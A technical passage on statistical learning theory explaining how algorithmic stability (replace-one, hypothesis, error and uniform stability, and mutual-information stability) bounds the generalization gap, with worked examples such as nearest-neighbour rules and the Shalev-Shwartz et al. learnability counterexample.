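# Algorithmic stability and mutual-information stability: how insensitivity to the training data bounds the generalization gap

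## The generalization gap and the identity that ties it to stability

A learning algorithm is stable if it returns nearly the same result when its training data change slightly. Learning theorists study stability because it limits how far a model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data. The idea goes back to statistical work on nearest-neighbour classifiers in the 1970s. More recent work uses information theory to measure how strongly the result depends on the whole training set.

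### The learning problem

An example $z$ is usually an input with its correct label, such as an image and the name of the animal in it. A training set $S = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ consists of $n$ examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution $\mu$. A learning algorithm $A$ takes $S$ and returns a hypothesis $W = A(S)$ from a set of candidates, such as the possible settings of a neural network's weights. Many algorithms also use random numbers, so $W$ can vary even when $S$ does not.

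A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ scores hypothesis $w$ on example $z$, from 0 (best) to $M$ (worst). In classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes $M = 1$ and turns average loss into an error rate. Every hypothesis then has a loss on fresh data and a training loss:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(w,Z), \qquad L_S(w) = \frac{\ell(w,Z_1) + \dots + \ell(w,Z_n)}{n}.$$

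The generalization gap is $L(W) - L_S(W)$, the learned hypothesis's expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. A classifier that errs on 2% of its training examples and 7% of new ones has a gap of 5 percentage points. Whoever trained it sees only the 2%, so a bound on the gap is useful. Excess risk, $L(W) - \inf_w L(w)$, compares the learned hypothesis with the best one available. If the best hypothesis in the set errs on 4% of new examples, the same classifier has an excess risk of 3 points.

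A model can have a small generalization gap and still perform badly. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis has an expected gap of zero, but its excess risk can be enormous. If the algorithm instead picks the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, its expected excess risk is at most its expected gap, as Xu and Raginsky (2017) point out in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. This is because the lowest training loss is on average no higher than the best achievable loss on fresh data, since $\mathbb{E}\inf_w L_S(w) \le \inf_w \mathbb{E}L_S(w) = \inf_w L(w)$.

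### Why the law of large numbers does not apply

For a hypothesis fixed before anyone sees the data, the gap poses no difficulty. The losses $\ell(w,Z_1), \dots, \ell(w,Z_n)$ are independent with mean $L(w)$, and their average settles near that mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, says how fast:

$$\Pr\big(|L(w) - L_S(w)| > \alpha\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\alpha^2/M^2).$$

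With 1,000 examples, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier is off by more than 5 points with probability at most 1.4%.

The argument does not hold for $W$. The learned hypothesis depends on the same observations used to compute its training loss, so the $n$ losses are no longer independent draws with mean $L(W)$ (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026, *Algorithmic Stability I*).

A rule that memorises its training data can have a large generalization gap. Suppose the rule stores ten training examples whose inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and whose labels are fair coin flips. It answers a stored input with its stored label and any other input with 0. Its training loss is 0, but its loss on fresh data is 1/2, because a new input almost surely matches no stored input and the default answer is right half the time. The gap is therefore 1/2, and it would be the same with ten million examples.

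A hypothesis fixed in advance has a $2^{-10}$ chance, about one in a thousand, of labelling all ten examples correctly. The memorising rule always labels them correctly because it selects its hypothesis after the labels are known, from a collection with one member for each of the 1,024 possible label patterns. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives a more extreme example, in which each hypothesis is a finite set of points and the loss is 1 on any point outside the set. Storing the sample gives a training loss of 0 and a loss of 1 on fresh data, the largest gap the loss permits, at every sample size.

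### Controlling the class or controlling the algorithm

The classical remedy is uniform convergence: bound $|L(w) - L_S(w)|$ for every hypothesis in the class at once, and the bound must then hold for whichever one the algorithm selects. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ this takes Hoeffding's inequality plus a sum of the failure probabilities over all hypotheses. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives for error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis satisfies

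$$|L(w) - L_S(w)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Searching over more hypotheses raises the bound surprisingly little. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one hypothesis and 3.0 points for a million.

Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines dividing the plane. In binary classification, a class can be learned under any data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

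The simplest nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and gives a new input the label of the closest stored input. For any finite set of distinct points with any labels, training on exactly those pairs produces a classifier that reproduces the labels. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and uniform convergence gives no useful bound on the generalization gap. Yet nearest-neighbour rules often predict well, and a single stored example affects predictions only for inputs near it.

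William Rogers, Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner obtained the first quantitative results based on that observation. In *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, Rogers and Wagner (1978) studied rules whose answer depends only on the $k$ nearest stored examples. They compared the true error rate with its leave-one-out estimate, which tests on each example a model trained without it, and showed that the mean-square difference is at most a constant divided by $n$. In *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) bounded the probability of a large difference by a quantity that shrinks exponentially in $n$.

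They had good reason to work with the leave-one-out estimate. Devroye and Wagner note that when the inputs have a continuous distribution, the single-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error whatever its true error. On coin-flip labels, its generalization gap is therefore 0.5, the same as the memorising rule's.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) made the change of strategy explicit in *Stability and Generalization*. Uniform convergence bounds the probability that the supremum of $|L(w) - L_S(w)|$ over the class is large. They instead bounded the probability that $|L(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))|$ is large for a given algorithm $A$, because an algorithm may never visit most of its class and the class may be hard even to describe. This approach is compatible with the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability, because learnability is a requirement over all distributions. *Uniform convergence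 may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) points out that an algorithm can generalize well on one distribution without uniform convergence.

### The replace-one identity

An exact formula connects the expected gap to the effect of single examples. Let $Z'_1, \dots, Z'_n$ be further independent draws from $\mu$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $Z'_i$ in the place of $Z_i$. The sets $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ are neighbouring training sets: they have the same size and differ in exactly one example. Lemma 7 of Bousquet and Elisseeff states that, for an algorithm that disregards the order of its examples and for every $i$,

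$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), Z'_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), Z'_i)\big].$$

The right-hand side takes the loss at $Z'_i$ of a model trained without that point and subtracts the loss at the same point of a model that had it swapped into its training set.

The proof handles the two terms of the gap separately. Since $Z'_i$ is independent of $S$, it is a fresh test point for $A(S)$, so $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z'_i) = \mathbb{E}\,L(A(S))$.

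The expected training loss is the average of the $n$ terms $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S), Z_i)$, each of them a loss at a point inside the training set. Now exchange the names of $Z_i$ and $Z'_i$. Both are independent draws from $\mu$, so the exchange leaves every expectation as it was, but it turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and $Z_i$ into $Z'_i$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S), Z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}), Z'_i).$$

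When the algorithm's output does not depend on the order of the training examples, all $n$ terms are equal, so the expected training loss equals any one of them. Subtracting it from the expected loss on a fresh example gives the identity.

For an algorithm that depends on the order of the training examples, the same argument works with the right-hand side averaged over $i$, which is the form Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove. For a randomised algorithm, the expectation is also over its random numbers. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) adds a version that tests at the removed point, where the expected gap also equals the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), Z_i) - \ell(A(S), Z_i)]$.

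Every step in the proof is an equality, and none depends on the size of the hypothesis class. For the memorising rule, the expected loss at $Z'_i$ is 1/2 when the training sample excludes that point and 0 when it includes it. The difference is the gap of 0.5 found above.

For comparison, suppose a less sensitive algorithm returns the average of its ten examples. Each example $z$ is a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is a number $w$ with loss $(w-z)^2$. The expected loss is $1/4 + 1/40 = 0.275$ on a new example and $1/4 - 1/40 = 0.225$ on a training example, so the expected gap is 0.05. With $n$ examples the gap is $1/(2n)$, because each example has a weight of only $1/n$ in the average.

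The effect of swapping a training example depends on where the loss is evaluated. When a nearest-neighbour rule stores many examples, swapping one of them seldom changes the prediction at an unrelated input, but it always changes what is stored at the swapped-in point. With coin-flip labels, the whole generalization gap comes from the change at that point. The training loss can therefore be an unreliable guide to the loss on new data even when the rule is insensitive at typical new inputs. One way to prevent this is to require uniform stability, which means that the loss changes by at most $\gamma$ at every test point and for every pair of neighbouring training sets. The identity then gives an expected gap between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.

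### Bounds in expectation and bounds with high probability

The identity averages the gap over all the training sets that $\mu$ might produce, but someone who trains a model has only one. If the gap were $+0.3$ on half of all training sets and $-0.3$ on the other half, its expectation would be zero, yet the training loss would be off by $0.3$ every time. A high-probability bound can rule this out by guaranteeing that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, the trained model's gap is at most a stated number, which grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

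Markov's inequality offers a cheap passage from one kind of bound to the other. If the expected absolute gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then the absolute gap exceeds $\varepsilon/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Two things limit its use. It needs the expectation of $|L(W) - L_S(W)|$, where positive and negative gaps cannot cancel, and the identity controls only the signed version. (Excess risk is never negative, so there the inequality applies directly.)

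The dependence on $\delta$ is also poor. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for an error rate. At $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is 0.2, and at $\delta = 0.01$ it is 1, which gives no information. Comparing a hundred models with a total failure probability of 5% requires $\delta = 0.0005$ for each. Moving from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the Markov bound by 100, but it multiplies a Hoeffding-type bound, which grows with $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}$, by only 1.5. Much of the technical work on stability aims to obtain this logarithmic dependence.

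### Sub-Gaussian loss, KL divergence and mutual information

Hoeffding's inequality assumes a bounded loss, but what its proof needs is only that large deviations be rare. A random variable $U$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(U - \mathbb{E}U)} \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every real } \lambda.$$

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality, so under this condition the tails of $U$ are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Any loss between 0 and $M$ is $M/2$-sub-Gaussian. For a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $\sigma = 1/2$, and at $\lambda = 2$ the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.50. Averaging $n$ independent copies divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of a hundred independent losses of this kind is 0.05-sub-Gaussian.

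The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let $P$ be the distribution of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and $Q$ that of a fair coin. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \approx 0.51$ nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it is infinite when $P$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $Q$.

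Mutual information applies this measure to dependence. It is the divergence between the joint distribution of the training set and the output and the distribution the pair would have if they were independent:

$$I(S;W) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{S,W}\,\|\,P_S \otimes P_W\big).$$

For discrete outputs, the mutual information between $W$ and $S$ also equals $H(W) - H(W|S)$, which is how *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) defines it. Here $H$ is entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability, so the difference is how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $W$.

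Suppose the training set $S$ is one fair coin flip, and the algorithm outputs that flip but inverts it 10% of the time. The output $W$ is then heads or tails with equal probability, but it matches $S$ with probability 0.9, so $I(S;W)$ is the 0.37 nats just computed. An exact copy would carry $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and an output chosen without looking at $S$ would carry none. The memorising rule's output reveals all ten of its coin-flip labels, which alone amount to $10\log 2 \approx 6.9$ nats.

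The loss does not appear in this definition and, as *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) observes, affects $I(S;W)$ only through the algorithm. The replace-one identity, by contrast, involves only losses. Xu and Raginsky nevertheless defined a form of stability by an upper bound on $I(S;W)$, reasoning that an output that depends less on its training set has less opportunity to overfit it.

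## Hypothesis stability and other average-case definitions

The replace-one identity controls only the signed average of the generalization gap, so guarantees for a particular training set need stronger definitions of stability. The definitions in use differ in how they alter the training set, where they test the two resulting models, and what they average over.

### What each definition averages over

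Let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the training set without $Z_i$, and let $Z$ be a fresh test point. As before, $S^{(i)}$ has $Z'_i$ in place of $Z_i$.

| Definition | Requirement | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability $\eta$ | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \ell(A(S),Z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z)\rvert\le\eta$ for every $i$ | training sets and fresh test points |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability $\eta_{\mathrm{pt}}$ | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \ell(A(S),Z_i)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)\rvert\le\eta_{\mathrm{pt}}$ for every $i$ | training sets and replacements; the test point is $Z_i$ |
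| Error stability $\eta_{\mathrm{err}}$ | $\lvert L(A(S))-L(A(S^{\setminus i}))\rvert\le\eta_{\mathrm{err}}$ for every $S$ and $i$ | test points only |
| On-average replace-one stability $\eta_{\mathrm{avg}}$ | $\big\lvert\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z'_i)-\ell(A(S),Z'_i)]\big\rvert\le\eta_{\mathrm{avg}}$ | training sets, replacements and positions, all before taking the absolute value |

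Hypothesis stability averages the absolute value of each change in loss, so positive and negative changes cannot cancel. It still does not control the training loss. For example, when the single-nearest-neighbour rule is trained on many points with coin-flip labels, $\eta$ is small but the generalization gap is 1/2. Pointwise hypothesis stability detects this problem because it measures the change in loss at the swapped-out point, which gives $\eta_{\mathrm{pt}}=1/2$.

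Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined the pointwise version by removing $Z_i$ instead of replacing it, but that definition does not imply the bound they derived from it. In the earlier example where each hypothesis is a set of points and the loss is 1 outside the set, suppose the whole interval from 0 to 1 is also a hypothesis. An algorithm returns the stored sample when $n$ is even and the whole interval when $n$ is odd. For even $n$, the models trained with and without $Z_i$ both have zero loss at $Z_i$, so the algorithm is perfectly stable under the removal definition. Yet the stored sample has a generalization gap of 1 when the data distribution is continuous. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil corrected the definition in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2005) by comparing models trained on sets of equal size, and credited Poggio and co-workers with finding the mistake.

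Error stability ignores which test points a model gets wrong and compares only the expected losses. It comes from Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, who allowed the requirement to fail on a small fraction of training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff required it for every training set, and stated that hypothesis stability implies it. Only an averaged form follows. For a fixed $S$,

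$$\lvert L(A(S))-L(A(S^{\setminus i}))\rvert\le\mathbb{E}_Z\,\lvert\ell(A(S),Z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z)\rvert,$$

because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Taking the expectation over $S$ gives $\mathbb{E}_S\lvert L(A(S))-L(A(S^{\setminus i}))\rvert\le\eta$. An average of at most $\eta$ still leaves room for a large value on a rare training set.

For example, suppose 90% of labels are 1 and the algorithm always predicts the more common label in its training set, or 0 in a tie. With $n=101$, a training set might contain 51 ones and 50 zeros. Removing a one produces a tie, and the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Such training sets have a total probability of about $10^{-23}$, so $\eta$ is even smaller, but the worst-case $\eta_{\mathrm{err}}$ is 0.8. The averaged form does imply Kearns and Ron's version, since by Markov's inequality the expected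 loss changes by $t$ or more with probability at most $\eta/t$.

On-average replace-one stability, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, is the weakest requirement that still controls the expected gap. By the replace-one identity, the quantity inside the definition's absolute value equals the negative of the expected gap, so requiring this stability is the same as requiring a small expected gap. The definition becomes informative for algorithms that also nearly minimise the training loss.

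### From a second moment to a probability

Hypothesis stability leads naturally to a bound on the leave-one-out estimate,

$$L_{\mathrm{loo}}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z_i).$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff adapted an argument by Devroye and Wagner to show, for an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L(A(S))-L_{\mathrm{loo}}(S))^2\big]\le\frac{M^2}{2n}+3M\eta.$$

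The proof expands the square into $\mathbb{E}[L^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[L\,L_{\mathrm{loo}}]+\mathbb{E}[L_{\mathrm{loo}}^2]$. If $a_i$ denotes the loss at the left-out point $Z_i$, the last term contains $n$ squares $a_i^2$ and $n(n-1)$ products $a_ia_j$, all divided by $n^2$. Since $a_i\le M$, the squares contribute at most $\frac{M}{n}\mathbb{E}[a_i]$. This bound exceeds $\frac1n\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j]$ by $\frac1n\mathbb{E}[a_i(M-a_j)]$, which is at most $M^2/(2n)$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

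What remains is a combination of products of two losses at different points:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S),Z)\,\ell(A(S),Z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S),Z)\,a_i]+\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j].$$

If the algorithm always returned the same hypothesis $w$, this combination would be $L(w)^2-2L(w)^2+L(w)^2=0$. In general, the models in the three terms are trained on slightly different sets. Since all the examples are independent draws from $\mu$, Bousquet and Elisseeff can rename them to rewrite the combination as a sum of three products. One factor in each product is the change in loss at a fresh point when one example is removed from the training set, and the other lies between $-M$ and $M$. Each product has an expectation of at most $M\eta$, so together they give the term $3M\eta$.

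Chebyshev's inequality finishes the conversion. If $\mathbb{E}[X^2]\le v$, then $|X|$ exceeds $\sqrt{v/\delta}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(A(S))\le L_{\mathrm{loo}}(S)+\sqrt{\frac{M^2+6Mn\eta}{2n\delta}}.$$

This is the leave-one-out half of their Theorem 11. The other half replaces $L_{\mathrm{loo}}(S)$ with the training loss $L_S(A(S))$ and $\eta$ with $\eta_{\mathrm{pt}}$. Both papers have 12 instead of 6 in that half, but the same argument gives 6 under the corrected definition.

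For the margin to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, the stability $\eta$ must shrink like $1/n$. With $n\eta$ held constant, the sample size needed for a given margin grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005, as in the earlier comparison of a hundred models, makes the margin ten times as large. Under uniform stability, the dependence on $1/\delta$ is only logarithmic.

### The nearest-neighbour example

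Under 0–1 loss, the single-nearest-neighbour rule has hypothesis stability $\eta\le1/n$. Removing $Z_i$ changes predictions only inside its cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other stored example. The $n$ cells cover the input space, so their probabilities sum to 1, and by symmetry each has expected probability $1/n$.

A rule that takes a majority vote among the $k$ nearest examples can change its answer at a test input only if the removed example was one of the $k$ voters. This has probability $k/n$, so $\eta\le k/n$. With $M=1$, the leave-one-out margin becomes

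$$\sqrt{\frac{1+6k}{2n\delta}}.$$

For $k=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.56 at $n=1{,}000$, which is too large to be useful for an error rate, and 0.056 at $n=100{,}000$. The rule's infinite VC dimension does not affect either figure.

The formula favours small $k$. At $n=1{,}000$, the margin is 0.26 for $k=1$ and 0.56 for $k=5$. Bousquet and Elisseeff found this counter-intuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be less sensitive to noise. It happens partly because $k/n$ includes every removal that affects the vote, even the many that leave its outcome unchanged. Devroye and Wagner had proved a bound of $\frac4n\sqrt{k/(2\pi)}$, which is smaller than $k/n$ from $k=3$ onwards and lowers the margin for $k=5$ and $n=1{,}000$ to 0.47. Their exponential bounds do not depend on $k$.

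### Whether the cost in δ is avoidable

Kearns and Ron give an example in which the leave-one-out estimate does fail this often. Every input is identical, the labels are fair coin flips, and the algorithm predicts the majority label of its training set. Its true error rate is always 1/2. When $n$ is even and the labels split equally, leaving out any example puts its label in the minority, so the model trained on the rest misclassifies it. The leave-one-out estimate is then 1.

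An equal split has probability about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 2.5% for 1,000 examples. If the margin grew only with $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ and shrank like $1/\sqrt n$, the probability of an error of 1/2 would fall exponentially in $n$. Here $\eta$ is half the probability of an equal split, about 1.3%, and the Chebyshev argument bounds the probability of an error of 1/2 by 15%. This bound is six times the true probability, but both fall at the same rate, $1/\sqrt n$.

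For excess risk, changing the algorithm can improve the dependence on $\delta$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a method due to Robert Schapire that divides the data into about $\log(2/\delta)+1$ parts. The algorithm trains once on each part except the last, which is used to choose among the resulting hypotheses. The runs are unlikely to all fail, so the guarantee depends on $\log(1/\delta)$. However, each run trains on less data, about a fifth of the total when $\delta=0.05$.

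### Sanity-check bounds

Kearns and Ron were mainly interested in algorithms that minimise training error over a class of finite VC dimension $d$. Uniform convergence already guarantees that the training error of such an algorithm is within roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ of its true error. Leave-one-out estimation takes more computation, and practitioners use it because they expect it to be more accurate than the training error, but for most algorithms no theorem ruled out its being far less accurate. A sanity-check bound guarantees that the leave-one-out estimate is not much less accurate than the training error.

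Hypothesis stability is hard to establish for algorithms that minimise training error. A class may contain two hypotheses with nearly equal error rates that disagree on many inputs, and a few more training examples can switch the algorithm's output from one to the other. The output's error rate barely changes, which is why Kearns and Ron turned to error stability.

Their argument begins by showing that leave-one-out error is never below training error for such an algorithm. Suppose the full model errs on $Z_i$ but the model trained without $Z_i$ labels it correctly. The second model makes no more mistakes than the first on the other $n-1$ examples, so it would have fewer mistakes on $S$, which contradicts the choice of the first. Since uniform convergence keeps training error close to true error, the leave-one-out estimate is rarely far too low. On average, it equals the expected error of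 a model trained on $n-1$ examples, which error stability keeps close to that of the full model. An estimate that is nearly right on average and rarely far too low cannot often be far too high. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lvert L_{\mathrm{loo}}(S)-L(A(S))\rvert\le\frac8\delta\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)(\log(9n/d)+2)}{n}}.$$

This is a result about rates. With $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 examples, the right-hand side is 6.1, for a difference that cannot exceed 1.

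Kearns and Ron extended the argument to Gibbs algorithms, which choose a hypothesis at random with probability proportional to a prior weight times an exponential penalty on its training errors. The bound for these algorithms has extra terms for their error stability. They also proved that some error stability is necessary for an accurate leave-one-out estimate but not sufficient, because some algorithms with perfect error stability and a hypothesis class of constant VC dimension have arbitrarily poor leave-one-out estimates.

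### Stability on almost every training set

Error stability is also too weak to control the gap between training loss and expected loss. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) show this in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* with a variant of the memorising rule. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule copies the label of the nearest stored example if that example is within distance $d(n)$ of the input, and otherwise answers 1. If $d(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, the share of inputs affected by the stored examples tends to 0, so swapping one example hardly changes the expected loss. But the training loss is 0, and the rule answers 1 on almost all new inputs. If 40% of labels are 0, the gap tends to 0.4.

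Their remedy keeps a fixed limit on the change in loss but lets a small fraction of training sets and replacements violate it. They call an algorithm training stable if, outside that fraction, a swap changes two quantities by at most $b$: the loss at the swapped-in point and the average loss on the $n-1$ examples the two training sets share. The condition at the swapped-in point is the one that the rule above violates. If $b=\lambda/n$ for a constant $\lambda$ and the exceptional fraction is exponentially small in $n$, then for large $n$ and a suitable range of $\tau$,

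$$\Pr\big(\lvert L(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\rvert>\tau\big)\le4\exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2n}{1440(\lambda+M)^2}\right).$$

This result depends logarithmically on $\delta$, unlike the Chebyshev argument, but it assumes that exceptions are much rarer. The constants are large, so for $\lambda=M=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a sample size of about 2.5 million.

Kutin and Niyogi also connect stability with learnability when some hypothesis in the class labels everything correctly. A training-error minimiser then has zero training loss, so its generalization gap equals its error rate. If a new point is swapped into the training set, the retrained model has zero loss there, so the change in loss at that point equals the loss of the original model, which had not seen it. A small change at most such points therefore means a small error rate. They deduce that the class has finite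 VC dimension if and only if such minimisers are stable in this sense, with the same exponential rate for every distribution of inputs and every correct hypothesis in the class.

Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) dropped the assumption of a perfect hypothesis. They showed that empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, approaches the best loss in the class as $n$ grows if and only if it satisfies a form of stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the necessity argument assumes that learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent. Where that equivalence holds, stability characterises only problems that uniform convergence already characterises.

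### A learnable problem without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study a broader setting, in which the loss can be any bounded function of a hypothesis and an example. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk tends to zero at a rate that holds for every data distribution. Their counterexample asks for the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. A hypothesis $w$ is a vector of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each example consists of a point $x$ in the same ball and a mask $\alpha$ that marks each coordinate as observed (1) or missing (0). The loss is the distance over the observed coordinates,

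$$\ell(w,(x,\alpha))=\sqrt{\sum_j\alpha_j(w_j-x_j)^2}.$$

Suppose $x$ is always the zero vector and each coordinate is observed independently with probability 1/2. The best hypothesis is $w=0$, with zero loss. A given coordinate is missing from all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so with infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate $j$ is almost surely missing from all of them. The vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere then has zero training loss, but its expected loss is 1/2. Uniform convergence therefore fails at every sample size. With only $2^n$ coordinates, an unobserved one still exists with probability above 0.63, so the argument doesn't depend on infinite dimension.

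So far, an algorithm that minimises training loss could still return $w=0$. To rule this out, the paper adds the term $0.01\sum_j2^{-j}(w_j-1)^2$ to the loss, which pulls every coordinate towards 1. Nothing in the data counteracts this pull on an unobserved coordinate, so the unique minimiser has length 1. Every vector of that length has an expected loss of at least 1/2, whereas the zero vector's is only 0.01, so empirical risk minimization fails however much data it has.

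The problem is nevertheless learnable. Adding a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the training loss makes the minimiser stable, because moving it far would cost more than one example can repay. For any loss that is convex in $w$ and changes by at most $\Lambda\lVert w-w'\rVert$ between two hypotheses of length at most $B$, a suitable $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

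$$L(W)-\inf_wL(w)\le\frac{4\Lambda B}{\sqrt{\delta n}}\left(1+\frac{8}{\delta n}\right).$$

For the modified counterexample this is below 0.06 at $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, while the unpenalised minimiser's excess risk is at least 0.49.

Because of the unobserved coordinate, uniform convergence fails in a ball of any radius, so the penalty does not work by restricting the class to short vectors. A fixed limit on length cannot replace the penalty either. The limit would have to shrink to 0 if $x$ is always zero and approach 1 if $x$ is always a particular unit vector, but it must be set without knowing which case holds.

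### Stability characterises learnability

The general theorem uses a stability condition that holds for every training set $S$, every choice of replacements and every test point $z$, but averages over the position of the swap:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lvert\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)-\ell(A(S),z)\rvert\le\varepsilon_n,\qquad\varepsilon_n\to0.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm satisfies this condition and comes close to minimising training loss, in expectation and under every distribution, as $n$ grows.

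Sufficiency follows because the expected excess risk is at most the expected gap, which stability bounds by $\varepsilon_n$, plus the expected amount by which the algorithm's training loss exceeds the minimum.

The proof of necessity takes any algorithm $A$ that learns the problem and runs it on only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples. Replacing an unused example doesn't change the output, so the change in loss, averaged over the choice of replaced example, is at most $M/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for $M=1$ and 10,000 examples. The output's training loss is close to its expected loss because nearly all of $S$ went unused in training, and its expected loss is close to the best possible because $A$ learns the problem. The proof must still show that the lowest training loss in the class is not far below the best expected loss.

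This step uses the requirement that $A$ succeed under every distribution, including the uniform distribution on the $n$ training examples in $S$. Suppose $A$ is given a much smaller random sample from that distribution. Expected loss under it is the training loss $L_S$, so $A$ must return a hypothesis that nearly minimises $L_S$. If the sample is small enough, it rarely contains the same example twice, and without repeats it is also an ordinary sample from $\mu$, so the same hypothesis nearly minimises expected loss under $\mu$. Because $A$ did not see most of $S$, the hypothesis has nearly the same loss on $S$ as under $\mu$. The minimum training loss and the minimum expected loss must therefore be close.

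The theorem characterises learnable problems, but an unstable algorithm can still learn one. Suppose each hypothesis is a finite set, and the loss is 1 on points inside it and 0 elsewhere. An algorithm returns its sample, or the empty set if the sample contains a repeated point. On continuous data its training loss is 1 and its loss on new data is 0, so it is unstable and has a gap of $-1$. Its excess risk is still zero, and the paper proves that the algorithm learns under every distribution.

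Such exceptions cannot occur among algorithms that nearly minimise training loss under every distribution. These algorithms learn if and only if their on-average replace-one stability tends to zero under every distribution. This definition is weak in general because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. Little cancellation occurs for a near-minimiser, because its training loss is seldom far above its expected loss. With few large negative gaps to offset the positive ones, a small average gap implies that large gaps are rare.

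Deterministic algorithms need the average over the position of the swap. If the only hypotheses are 0 and 1 and the loss is $|w-z|$ for $z$ equal to 0 or 1, any swap that changes the output changes the loss by 1. Majority vote learns this problem, but only a constant algorithm avoids such changes. A randomised algorithm can avoid this difficulty by training on a random subset of $\sqrt n$ examples, so that any particular example seldom matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that every learnable problem has a randomised learning algorithm whose loss, averaged over its random numbers, changes by a vanishing amount at every test point and for every pair of neighbouring training sets.

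## Uniform stability and guarantees that hold with high probability

Uniform stability is a worst-case requirement, whereas hypothesis stability only constrains an average. Under this stronger requirement, the margin of the bound depends logarithmically on $1/\delta$, instead of growing like $1/\sqrt\delta$ as it does in the Chebyshev bound for hypothesis stability.

### Replacing an example or removing one

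As a formula, uniform stability $\gamma$ means that, for all neighbouring training sets $S$ and $S'$ and every test point $z$,

$$\lvert\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\rvert\le\gamma.$$

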